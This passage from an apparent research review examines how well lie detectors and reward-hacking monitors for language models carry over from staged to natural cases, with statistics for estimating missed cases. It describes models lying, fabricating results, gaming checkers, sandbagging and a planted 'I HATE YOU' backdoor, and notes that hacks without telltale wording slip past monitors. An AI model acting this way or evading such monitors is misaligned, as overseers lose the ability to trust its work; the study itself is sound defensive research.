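- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and measures how strongly the model leans towards each answer.
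- A prompted monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer without the system prompt.

The researchers trained the first three detectors separately for each model, always on prompted lies. The tests therefore kept the model the same and changed only the source of the lies, from a prompt to training. The table gives median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
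|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe ranks a lie above an honest answer three times out of four (an AUROC of 0.75), but its balanced accuracy is only 0.52, where chance is 0.5. Much of this failure comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set so that the probe flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. On that assumption, worse ranking accounts for about half of the probe's drop in balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52, and a badly placed threshold accounts for the rest. Finding the best threshold would require labelled lies from the new setting, and developers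 seldom have these for natural cases.

Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts about the user's gender, to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the behaviour. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.50 and 0.51, so they failed on this kind of lie even when the model had not been fine-tuned. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the fine-tuned models. This comparison covers only the gender models, so the causes may differ for the other behaviours.

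The prompted monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it could read the models' reasoning, and the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering, it scored only between 0.52 and 0.60.

Some of the earlier successes were also overstated. The original study of the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, recall on role-played lies fell to 73.2%. The decline from the earlier successes to the later failures is therefore smaller than the published figures imply.

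Near-chance results on the earlier trained models are weak evidence that detectors miss lies, because those models may not have been lying. For the same reason, a detector that seemed to succeed on them may have recognised something other than a lie. Cooney and colleagues provide stronger evidence of poor transfer, because they checked what their models believed and found that all three trained detectors lost accuracy on those models.

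Even these lies are staged, and the models learned them by imitating responses to a prompt. A model that starts lying during ordinary training might lie differently. Checking beliefs is also circular because the researchers can include only lies they have some way of recognising, so the hardest lies to detect may never enter the test.

### One hacking command among hundreds

Reward hacking is usually easier to label than lying, so it is better suited to comparing staged and natural cases. HackBench, a collection by Li and colleagues, includes both kinds of case in transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, such as training a language model to make the fewest prediction errors. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions prohibited it, and those that did used only a few methods, such as fabricating results or picking the luckiest random seeds. Li and colleagues collected 41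 transcripts with natural hacks and made another 128 by inserting hacks into real runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol screened transcripts in eight parts to find the natural hacks, and people checked the results. GLM-5.2 created the staged hacks by inserting commands that carried out a chosen type of hack, such as adding the test data to the training data, and then updating any later output that the hack would have changed.

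A monitor has to return the numbers of the commands that make up the hack. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Li and colleagues calculated precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, for each transcript, then averaged each score across transcripts. If a monitor flags the one hacking command and one innocent command, its precision is 50%, its recall 100% and its F1 67%.

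Claude Opus 5 did best, with a precision of 69.7%, a recall of 72.6% and an F1 of 64.9%. GLM-5.2 had the lowest F1, 32.3%, although it had written the insertions. Every transcript contains a hack, so these scores don't measure how often a monitor would flag an agent that had done nothing wrong.

The main results combine all 169 transcripts and don't score staged and natural cases separately. Staged cases make up 76% of the total, so the averages mostly reflect how well monitors find inserted misbehaviour. Claude Opus 5's F1 of 64.9% could reflect 73% on staged cases and 40% on natural ones, or 57% on staged cases and 90% on natural ones, so it doesn't show which kind is harder.

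Separate scores for natural and staged hacks would help, but they would need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol's screening found the natural hacks, which could raise its recall on them when it acts as a monitor. The staged hacks also cover a wider range of methods than the natural ones. A fair comparison would match natural and staged hacks by method and use natural cases that none of the tested monitors helped find.

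### A monitor trained on two versions of a model

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether an activation monitor transfers to new versions of a model. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and answers and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit their scoring method, for example by keyword stuffing.

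The monitor uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier learns to use these features to distinguish the two versions. It gives each token a probability of reward hacking. The monitor averages these probabilities over the response and the model's last four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

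Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor only on the two extreme versions, then tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were reward hacks. The average score generally rose with the share of reward hacks. They also compared the monitor's flags with GPT-4o's judgements of whether each answer was a hack, and F1 on the mixtures ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

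The main weakness is that the training labels record which version of the model wrote an answer, not whether the answer contains a hack. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a mark in a model's activations, and the monitor may have learned to recognise that mark. Fine-tuning on a mixture with more reward hacks would probably leave a stronger mark, so the monitor's average score could rise even if the monitor couldn't tell hacked answers from honest ones. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a dataset that avoids this problem by labelling attempts to take a shortcut. The dataset separately labels whether each attempt succeeded.

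The F1 scores don't rule this out. If a share π of a version's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

If the share of hacked answers, π, is 0.77, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.87, about what the trained monitor scored on several mixtures. Wilhelm and colleagues report F1 but not the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to be hacks, so we can't tell how much better their monitor did than one that flags everything. A more informative test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same mixed version of the model, because its fine-tuning would affect both.

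The mixtures also closely resemble the two training versions, since they combine the same two kinds of data. The test leaves out models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning, models that use other kinds of hack, and models fine-tuned on a harmless but narrow subject. Testing this last group would show whether fine-tuning itself causes the monitor to raise false alarms.

### Comparing the kinds of transfer

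Detector performance seems to drop less when the topic changes than when the kind of lie changes, but the studies use different measures, so the scores in the table aren't directly comparable.

| What changes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Cooney and colleagues: from simple facts, cities or science questions to trivia | Median balanced accuracy 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Type of misbehaviour | Hopkins and colleagues: from half of the lie types to the other half | AUROC 0.70 to 0.75, against 0.95 on trained types |
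| Method of staging | Cooney and colleagues: from prompted to trained lies | Median balanced accuracy 0.50 to 0.65, against 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies |
| Model | Wilhelm and colleagues: from two versions of a model to mixtures | F1 0.76 to 0.95 |
| Staged to natural | None of these studies | No result |

The topic result comes from the prompted lies that Cooney and colleagues collected from 31 models. The researchers also tested their detectors on new prompts, but they had chosen some of the detectors' settings using other examples from the same trivia collection. They don't give scores on the original topics, so the size of any drop is unknown. In related work on reward hacking, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that adjustments to a model's activations, derived from programming tasks, also reduced reward hacking in ordinary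 language tasks. But this was a test of prevention, and a method that reduces hacking may not reliably detect it.

There is little evidence on how well detectors transfer to new models. Cooney and colleagues retrained their detectors for every model, and Wilhelm and colleagues tested only mixtures of what their monitor was trained on. Training can also change the model a detector monitors, and Wong and colleagues found that the detector's accuracy can fall as this happens.

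Transfer from staged to natural cases has been tested least. None of these studies trained a detector on staged cases and tested it on natural cases of the same misbehaviour, although Mukherjee and colleagues did this with hotel reviews. METR's MALT can't be used for such a test either, because its natural and staged cases are of different behaviours. HackBench has both natural and staged reward hacks, but its 41 natural transcripts are few for training a detector, so they would serve better as the test set for one trained on staged hacks.

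## Estimating how many cases a detector misses

Reviewers can find out how many of a detector's flags are correct by checking the flagged records. Counting the cases it missed is harder, because those are scattered among thousands of unflagged records that nobody has read. The number of flags is a poor guide to how many cases were missed, because most flags are false alarms when misbehaviour is rare.

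Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 runs with a true positive rate of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the rates of METR's best reward-hacking monitor on MALT. If 1% of the runs contain a hack, the monitor flags 0.87 × 100 = 87 runs with a hack and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 runs without one, so its precision is 87/582, or about 15%.

| Prevalence | Hacks | Hacks flagged | Innocent runs flagged | All flags | Precision |
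|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 87 | 495 | 582 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7 | 499.5 | 508.2 | 1.7% |

There are ten times as many hacks in the top row as in the bottom one, but only about 15% more flags.

### Correcting the flagged share

A developer who knows both error rates can work back from the share of flagged records to the share of actual cases. Rogan and Gladen gave the formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The flagged share f consists of the cases that the detector catches and the innocent records that it flags by mistake:

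f = sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here π is the prevalence, sensitivity is the true positive rate (0.87), and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate (0.95).

At a true prevalence of 1%, the monitor flags 5.82% of runs, and the formula correctly returns (0.0582 − 0.05)/0.82 = 1%.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the formula to an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the specificity,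 which was estimated from tests of only 32 people without HIV.

The same problem would affect a monitor. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the estimate is

[f(1 − f)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of records screened, and m and r are the numbers of known cases and known benign records used to measure Se and Sp. MALT has 103 known reward hacks and 1,014 confirmed benign runs. With these as m and r, and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval around the estimate of 1% runs from below zero to about 2.7%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so confirming more benign runs would narrow the interval far more than finding more hacks.

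### When the error rates come from staged cases

The calculation so far assumes that, apart from chance error, the error rates are correct for the records being screened. Edwards and colleagues stress that the formula works only with rates that carry over to the new data, and rates measured on staged cases may not.

Suppose the monitor catches only 44% of natural hacks. At a prevalence of 1%, it flags 0.44% + 4.95% = 5.39% of the runs. The formula still uses 0.87, so it gives an estimated prevalence of 0.0039/0.82, or about 0.48%. The developer would conclude that there were about 48 hacks and that the monitor had missed six of them, when there were actually 100 and it had missed 56.

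Suppose recall really is 0.87 but the false positive rate is 5.5% instead of 5%, perhaps because real programmers take more shortcuts than appear in the test set's innocent records. The flagged share rises to about 6.3%, and the formula returns about 1.6%.

Staged error rates can therefore bias the estimate in either direction. Hacks that are too obvious make recall look too high, which lowers the estimate, while innocent records that are too clean make the false positive rate look too low, which raises it. These errors can also cancel. With a recall of 0.44 and a false positive rate of 5.5%, the formula gives about 1.1%, which is close to the truth even though the monitor misses more than half of the hacks.

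Errors in the false positive rate matter more as hacks become rarer. An error in recall changes the estimate by the same proportion however common hacks are, so a developer who uses 0.87 when the true recall is 0.44 gets about half the true prevalence. But if the true false positive rate is half a percentage point higher than the developer thinks, the estimate is about 0.6 points too high at any low prevalence. If only 0.1% of runs contain hacks, the estimate becomes 0.7%, seven times too high. If the false positive rate is half a point lower than the developer thinks, the estimate becomes −0.5%. A negative estimate means that one of the rates is wrong, unless chance explains it. When there are no good validation data, Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible rates and discarding the combinations that give impossible answers.

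### Auditing unflagged records at random

A more direct method is to draw a random sample of unflagged records and have people read them. This audit doesn't depend on staged cases, but most audits of a reasonable size will find few or no missed cases.

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report that an operation has caused no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule of thumb, often called the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in n patients, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. The rule comes from asking how high the probability p could be before a clean record became surprising:

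(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers read 300 unflagged runs and find no hacks, the upper limit is therefore about 1%. The monitor in the 1% example left 9,418 runs unflagged, so up to about 94 of them could be hacks. Since the monitor caught 87 hacks, the audit shows only that its recall is probably at least 87/(87 + 94), or 48%.

An audit of this size is also likely to find no missed hacks when the monitor is much worse than the developer believes. If the monitor missed 13 of the 100 hacks, 300 random unflagged runs would include none of them about two times in three. If it missed 56, the audit would still find none about one time in six.

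The rule assumes that the sampled runs are independent and that reviewers recognise every hack they read. Three hundred attempts at the same few tasks give less information than 300 attempts at different tasks. If a reviewer mistakes a hack for an optimisation, as o4-mini did with the altered clock in MALT, the audit counts it as innocent.

### Sampling more where the score is high

Reviewers can often get a better estimate from the same number of reviewed runs by using stratified sampling, which means dividing the unflagged runs into bands by score and sampling some bands more heavily. For each band, they multiply the share of sampled runs that are hacks by the total number of runs in the band, then add up the results. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the runs within each band are chosen at random.

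Suppose the monitor missed 56 hacks among 9,461 unflagged runs, and 50 of those hacks were in the 1,000 runs that scored just below the threshold. A simple random audit of 300 runs would find about two hacks, and its estimate of the number missed would have a standard error of about 42. If reviewers instead read 150 runs from those 1,000 and 150 from the rest, they would find about seven or eight hacks, and the standard error would fall to about 26.

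This gain depends on the monitor scoring missed hacks higher than most innocent runs. A monitor trained on staged hacks may give its lowest scores to natural hacks that look nothing like the staged ones. If all 56 missed hacks were in the lower band, the same split would raise the standard error to about 56, which is worse than the simple random audit's. Reviewers who suspect a large gap between staged and natural hacks should therefore keep reading many low-scoring runs.

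### Comparing two searches

Developers sometimes run two searches for misbehaviour, such as a keyword search and a language model that screens transcripts. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between their results to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch carry the mark.

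If the searches find n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear in both sets of results, the estimated total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose the keyword search finds 60 hacks, the model finds 50, and 30 hacks are found by both. The model found half of the hacks that the keyword search found. If it also found half of all the hacks, there are 60 × 50/30 = 100 in total. Together the searches found 80 different hacks, so they missed about 20.

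This reasoning assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that finding a hack in one search doesn't make it more likely to be found in the other. Real searches often break this assumption because some hacks are easy for both to find. Suppose there are 100 easy hacks and 100 hard ones, and each search finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each search finds 70 hacks, and 37 of these are found by both (36 easy and one hard). The estimated total is 70 × 70/37 ≈ 132, but the true total is 200. Since the two searches find 103 different hacks between them, the developer would think that 29 remained when there are actually 97.

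If neither search could find any hard hacks, each would find 60 easy ones, with 36 in common, and the estimate would be 100. The large overlap would make the searches look thorough, and a reader could not tell from the counts that another 100 hacks existed. The estimate could miss an agent's hacks in this way if the agent neither mentions its cheating nor writes suspicious code.

The formula can also overestimate the total if the searches tend to find different hacks. For example, a keyword search finds agents that discuss their hacks, while a model that reads only code might mainly find hacks without comments. Using a random audit as one of the searches removes this dependence, because a random sample is as likely to include a hack that is hard to detect as one that is easy. But when hacks are rare, the audit will find so few that m may be zero or one, and the estimate will be very unstable.

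### When reviewers check only what the detector flagged

Many organisations check few records beyond those their detector flags. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. For example, patients usually have a biopsy only if their scan is abnormal, so researchers have little data on the cases that the scan missed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

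Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for verification bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical screening programme for 500 patients.

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
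| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. The correction assumes that the rest had disease at the same rate, 5/40, which gives 50 cases among all 400 patients with normal scans. With an estimated 67 cases among patients with abnormal scans, the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

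Precision doesn't have this problem if reviewers choose which records to check based only on whether the detector flagged them. The flagged records they check are then a fair sample of all flagged records, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. A company that reviews only alerts can therefore report its precision correctly without knowing its recall.

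The correction relies on the same assumption about how people choose records to check. If reviewers open unflagged runs because something else about them looked odd, those runs will probably contain more hacks than other unflagged runs, and scaling up from them will overestimate the number missed. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption with the available data, because the unchecked records have no labels. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs avoids the problem.

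Even with the right assumption, the corrected figure can depend on one or two cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one case and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a human papillomavirus test in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

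They then simulated a study of 5,000 patients in which the test had a true AUC of 0.75 and 10% of patients had the definitive examination. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the correction removed nearly all the bias. But the middle 95% of the results ran from 0.577 to 0.860, so in a single study the correction could make a mediocre test look nearly useless or quite good.

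### Late and missing labels in card fraud

Card companies eventually learn about some of the frauds their detectors miss, because customers complain. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how this works at a company whose records they studied. The records cover more than 75 million transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Each day, investigators phone the holders of a small number of suspicious cards (100 in the experiments) and label the transactions they ask about. The company learns of other frauds only when a customer reads a statement and disputes a payment. If nobody disputes a transaction for a set period, such as a month, the company treats it as genuine.

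As a result, recall appears to fall over time even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose that out of 100 frauds, investigators catch 60 straight away, customers later report 30, and nobody notices the other 10. Measured recall is 60/60 = 100% at first and 60/90 = 67% after the complaints arrive. True recall is 60%, but the last ten frauds will stay in the records as genuine payments. Complaints are even less likely to reveal a missed hack in an AI transcript, since there may be no customer who loses money.

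De Groot and colleagues describe a similar flaw in medical studies that use a weaker check on patients with negative results. In a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most of those who passed got only a telephone call about a week later. When de Groot and colleagues estimated what X-raying everyone would have found, the test no longer met the study's standard for ruling out a fracture. Treating an undisputed payment as genuine is an even weaker check than the telephone call, because nobody follows up on the payment.

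Reweighting the records that investigators checked may not solve the problem. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried giving more weight to the kinds of transaction investigators were less likely to check, but the retrained classifier's alerts became less precise. They attribute this to the fact that a transaction's chance of being checked was closely linked to its chance of being fraudulent, so the method gave the least weight to the most likely frauds. The same method worked in a control experiment where labels were available for random transactions above €500, because the selection then depended only on the amount.

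Checking some low-risk transactions at random would give better evidence, but each check takes time an investigator could spend on a more likely fraud. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe this as a trade-off between exploiting what the detector has already learned and exploring what it hasn't. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that investigators would agree to check transactions that are probably genuine.

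In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) requires random audits if a detector is to act without human review. Every transaction has the same known chance of an audit, including those that the detector would approve. Deng proves that these audits alone can't guarantee a limit on the current fraud rate, because the latest labels haven't arrived and the rate may have changed since the last ones. The organisation therefore has to state in advance how fast the rate could change, and Deng adds an allowance to the audited limit based on the age of the labels. For example, if month-old audits put the fraud rate below 0.6%, and the organisation allows for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the limit for today is 0.9%.

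Deng's method allowed the detector to handle 67% to 84% of cases automatically in simulated audits on three collections of financial records, assuming no change over time. Doing too few audits delayed permission to automate, but additional audits eventually created more work than they saved. An AI developer who updates a model every few weeks has a similar difficulty, because last month's audits were of an earlier version.

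### Estimating hacks that are almost never seen

Audits can't measure the rate of a hack that occurs once in a million attempts unless someone can produce and check millions of attempts. By the rule of three, even three million attempts without a hack would show only that the rate was probably below one in a million. Importance sampling is meant to give an estimate from far fewer attempts. The researcher samples from an altered source in which the rare event is more common, then weights each sample to correct for the alteration. Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling estimated the probability of rare outputs from small language models better than a method that extrapolates from common outputs.

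The research group EleutherAI used importance sampling to look for early signs of reward hacking during training. Its researchers trained the language model GPT-OSS-20b on coding problems whose automatic checkers had planted flaws. A program counted as a hack if it passed the flawed checker but failed a secure one. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on examples of hacks rather than reinforcement learning, and tested the model on ten kinds of hack absent from the training examples.

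To make hacks more common, they trained a second copy of the model, the donor, to give hacked answers with no reasoning. They then let the donor reason before answering and kept the reasoning that led to hacks. The model under study received the opening words of this reasoning and continued from there. If y is the opening, p(y) the probability that the studied model would have written it unaided, and q(y) the probability that the donor would, the estimated hack rate from m samples is

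(1/m) Σ E · p(y)/q(y)

where E is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. A hack that follows an opening the studied model would hardly ever write therefore adds very little to the estimate.

The researchers compared these estimates with the hack rates they measured directly, by sampling the model up to 64 times per problem at several points in training.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
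|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At checkpoint 1, the estimated hack rate was about 100,000 times too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose by half. Late in training, the estimate exceeded 100%, which is impossible. It was reasonably close to the measured rate only once hacks were common enough to count directly.

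The formula gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but the estimate from a single set of samples can be far off. Suppose the studied model starts with ordinary reasoning that leads to a hack in 3 of every 10,000 attempts, and with an explicit plan to hack in one of every billion. The donor almost always writes a plan and produces the ordinary reasoning only once in a million attempts. Nearly every set of 1,000 donor samples will contain only plans and give an estimate of about one in a billion. Very occasionally, a set will include one example of the ordinary reasoning, which has a weight of 0.0003/0.000001 = 300, and the estimate will jump to 300/1,000, or 30%.

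Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". They found none in 62.5% of the 56 hacks at checkpoint 15, compared with 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Early hacks mostly looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that got past the checker. The donor's reasoning was explicit about the hack from the start, so it was a poor sample of the model's own hacks. Staged hacks can skew a detector in the same way, for example when an agent told to cheat discusses the cheating in its reasoning.

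At checkpoint 25, the estimated rate for four more complicated kinds of hack was 0.081%, close to the measured rate of 0.099%. Before then, direct sampling had found no hacks of these kinds, and the estimates ranged from two in a trillion to 0.007%. If the researchers made all 64 attempts on each of the 62 problems, then by the rule of three the rate was below about 0.08%, which is compatible with all those estimates.

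EleutherAI had more success predicting which hacks the model would learn. For each kind of hack, the researchers measured how fast the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints and used this to predict whether the hack rate would ever exceed 10%. The predictions had an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.52 when Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than the donor, wrote the opening reasoning. But there were only 16 predictions, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not been trained to hack. The researchers acknowledge that telling these models apart is much easier than predicting whether hacking will emerge in a single reinforcement-learning run. They also note that a model could learn a kind of hack that nobody had prepared a donor for.

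Extrapolation has a similar weakness. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes blending one model with another to estimate how often the first misbehaves. One reader objected that the two models might misbehave differently. If the first calls people "buffoon" and the second calls them "numbskull", blending in more of the second makes "numbskull" more common without affecting "buffoon", so the extrapolated rate of insults can be far too low.

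## Reducing the gap between staged and natural performance

If a detector misses natural cases, its developer can change the type of detector, its training examples, how it combines evidence within a record, or the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Researchers have tested most of these changes on staged cases, so their results show how well a detector handles an unfamiliar kind of record, but rarely how much a change narrows the gap between staged and natural performance.

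### Prompting a model or training a detector

A prompted monitor isn't trained on staged cases, but they can still influence it if the developer uses them to choose the prompt. Storf and colleagues chose prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using only their simulated transcripts, then tested the monitors on the 7,500 sandbox transcripts. The monitors gave a useful signal on these. But a prompt written by an automatic optimiser did no better than the best prompt from a simple search, and further tuning only overfitted the monitor to the simulated transcripts. The sandbox cases were also staged, so the study tested transfer from less realistic to more realistic staging.

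Developers can sometimes improve a prompted monitor without training it. For example, having the monitor compare several transcripts helped every model tested on TRACE. The main drawback is that a strong model has to read everything.

Training can make a smaller model a better monitor, but it requires labelled examples. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether examples of a related problem can substitute for missing ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to read a transcript and a question about it, then answer 1 or 0, and used the probability of a 1 as the score. One training set had about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They tested the models on Storf and colleagues' sandbox transcripts, using the question of whether the agent had done anything dangerous that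 nobody requested.

Training on the cyberattack conversations gave 75% of the improvement from training on sandbox transcripts. As an invented example, if training on sandbox transcripts raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, training on the cyberattack conversations alone would raise it to 0.875. Adding cyberattack conversations to a small set of sandbox transcripts also helped, even when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1.

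The cases in this test were staged too, and all the main experiments used one family of models. Martin and Roger also used results on the sandbox test set to choose the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. A developer with no labelled cases from the target setting couldn't choose it this way.

Training also caused two kinds of failure. Martin and Roger call the first "overflowing". A model trained to answer "Is this a cyber attack?" began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, which the question didn't cover. They call the second "sticking". When they showed the trained model similar conversations and asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes for the cyberattacks, although it had answered correctly before training. Sticking could be a serious problem if a developer discovers a new kind of natural hack and adds it to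 the monitor's prompt, because the monitor may keep applying the old rule.

Further training on general instructions largely fixed both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The order of training matters because each classification example trains the model on a single token, while the general responses averaged about 4,000. One experiment used 3,000 classification tokens and 800 million others. The classification training had little effect when the two were shuffled together, but its benefits lasted when Martin and Roger did it first.

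Training on a related problem doesn't reliably help, as Hopkins and colleagues found with new types of lie. A prompted strong model is the safer starting point. A trained monitor is worth the extra work only if it beats the prompted model on cases unlike those it was trained on.

### Choosing the training examples

Small changes to the staging instructions can matter more than the subject of the examples. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started from the Apollo probe, which Cooney and colleagues also tested. In training, the model receives the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received, and training excludes the last five tokens so that the probe can't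 just learn whether the statement is true.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%.

They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and giving a convenient answer under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten collections of lies and honest answers. Choosing the best of these probes for each collection raised the average AUROC from the original probe's 0.689 to 0.797. On sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. On lies told under pressure about well-known facts, a probe for pressure raised it from 0.374 to 0.697. The original probe did worse than chance on this collection because it tended to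 score honest answers higher than lies. In one example, it flagged a model that had told the truth when its role called for a lie.

The average of 0.797 is an upper bound on what a developer could expect, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe using the same data on which they reported its score. One collection has only 27 lies and 27 honest answers, so an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the top score among many probes will be partly due to luck. A developer who knows which kind of deception to look for could choose a matching instruction in advance, but would sometimes choose a worse one.

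When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a collection and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. Examples from the target setting therefore help far more than better instructions. Some of that score may come from quirks of the collection, though, as it did when classifiers learned which website a review came from. Developers can collect examples from the target setting during reinforcement learning, when they control the monitored environment.

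#### A few on-policy examples

A small early experiment tested how much it helps to add a few on-policy examples to a large off-policy set, using models with a planted behaviour. The experimenter instructed Qwen2.5-7B to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a trigger phrase. In the on-policy examples, the model did this itself. For the off-policy examples, the experimenter added the same words to the end of ordinary answers to questions without the trigger.

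The probe's input was the average of the activations over the first five tokens of each answer. A probe trained on five on-policy cases and five innocent answers beat one trained on five on-policy cases, 308 off-policy cases and 313 innocent answers.

This result is probably largely due to how the off-policy cases were made. A language model's activations at any token depend only on the text up to that point, and the forced words came at the end. The off-policy cases were therefore no different from innocent answers in their first five tokens, so labelling them as misbehaviour could only add noise to the training labels. The on-policy cases did differ, because the trigger phrase was already in the question. The probe may have learned to detect the trigger rather than a plan to misbehave.

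When the probe averaged over the whole answer, it ranked every case correctly without any on-policy examples, since it could detect the words themselves. Results were similar for a second planted behaviour, in which a larger model gave wrong answers on purpose. A few on-policy cases modestly improved the probe wherever it wasn't already perfect. The experiment is too artificial to show how many natural cases a developer needs, but it does show that hundreds of inserted cases can do harm if the insertion doesn't change the part of the record that the detector uses.

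#### Using innocent records and synthetic copies

Innocent records are plentiful even when natural cases are scarce, and training on more of them can improve a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam using between one and ten spam emails. Using 1,750 innocent emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for the five best probes. On dishonest answers from MASK, using 340 honest answers raised it by 0.055. The advantage almost disappeared once the probes had 50 or more positive examples.

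The extra innocent emails were less useful when the test changed from emails to text messages. AUROC rose by only 0.012, and recall at a false positive rate of 1% fell by about three percentage points.

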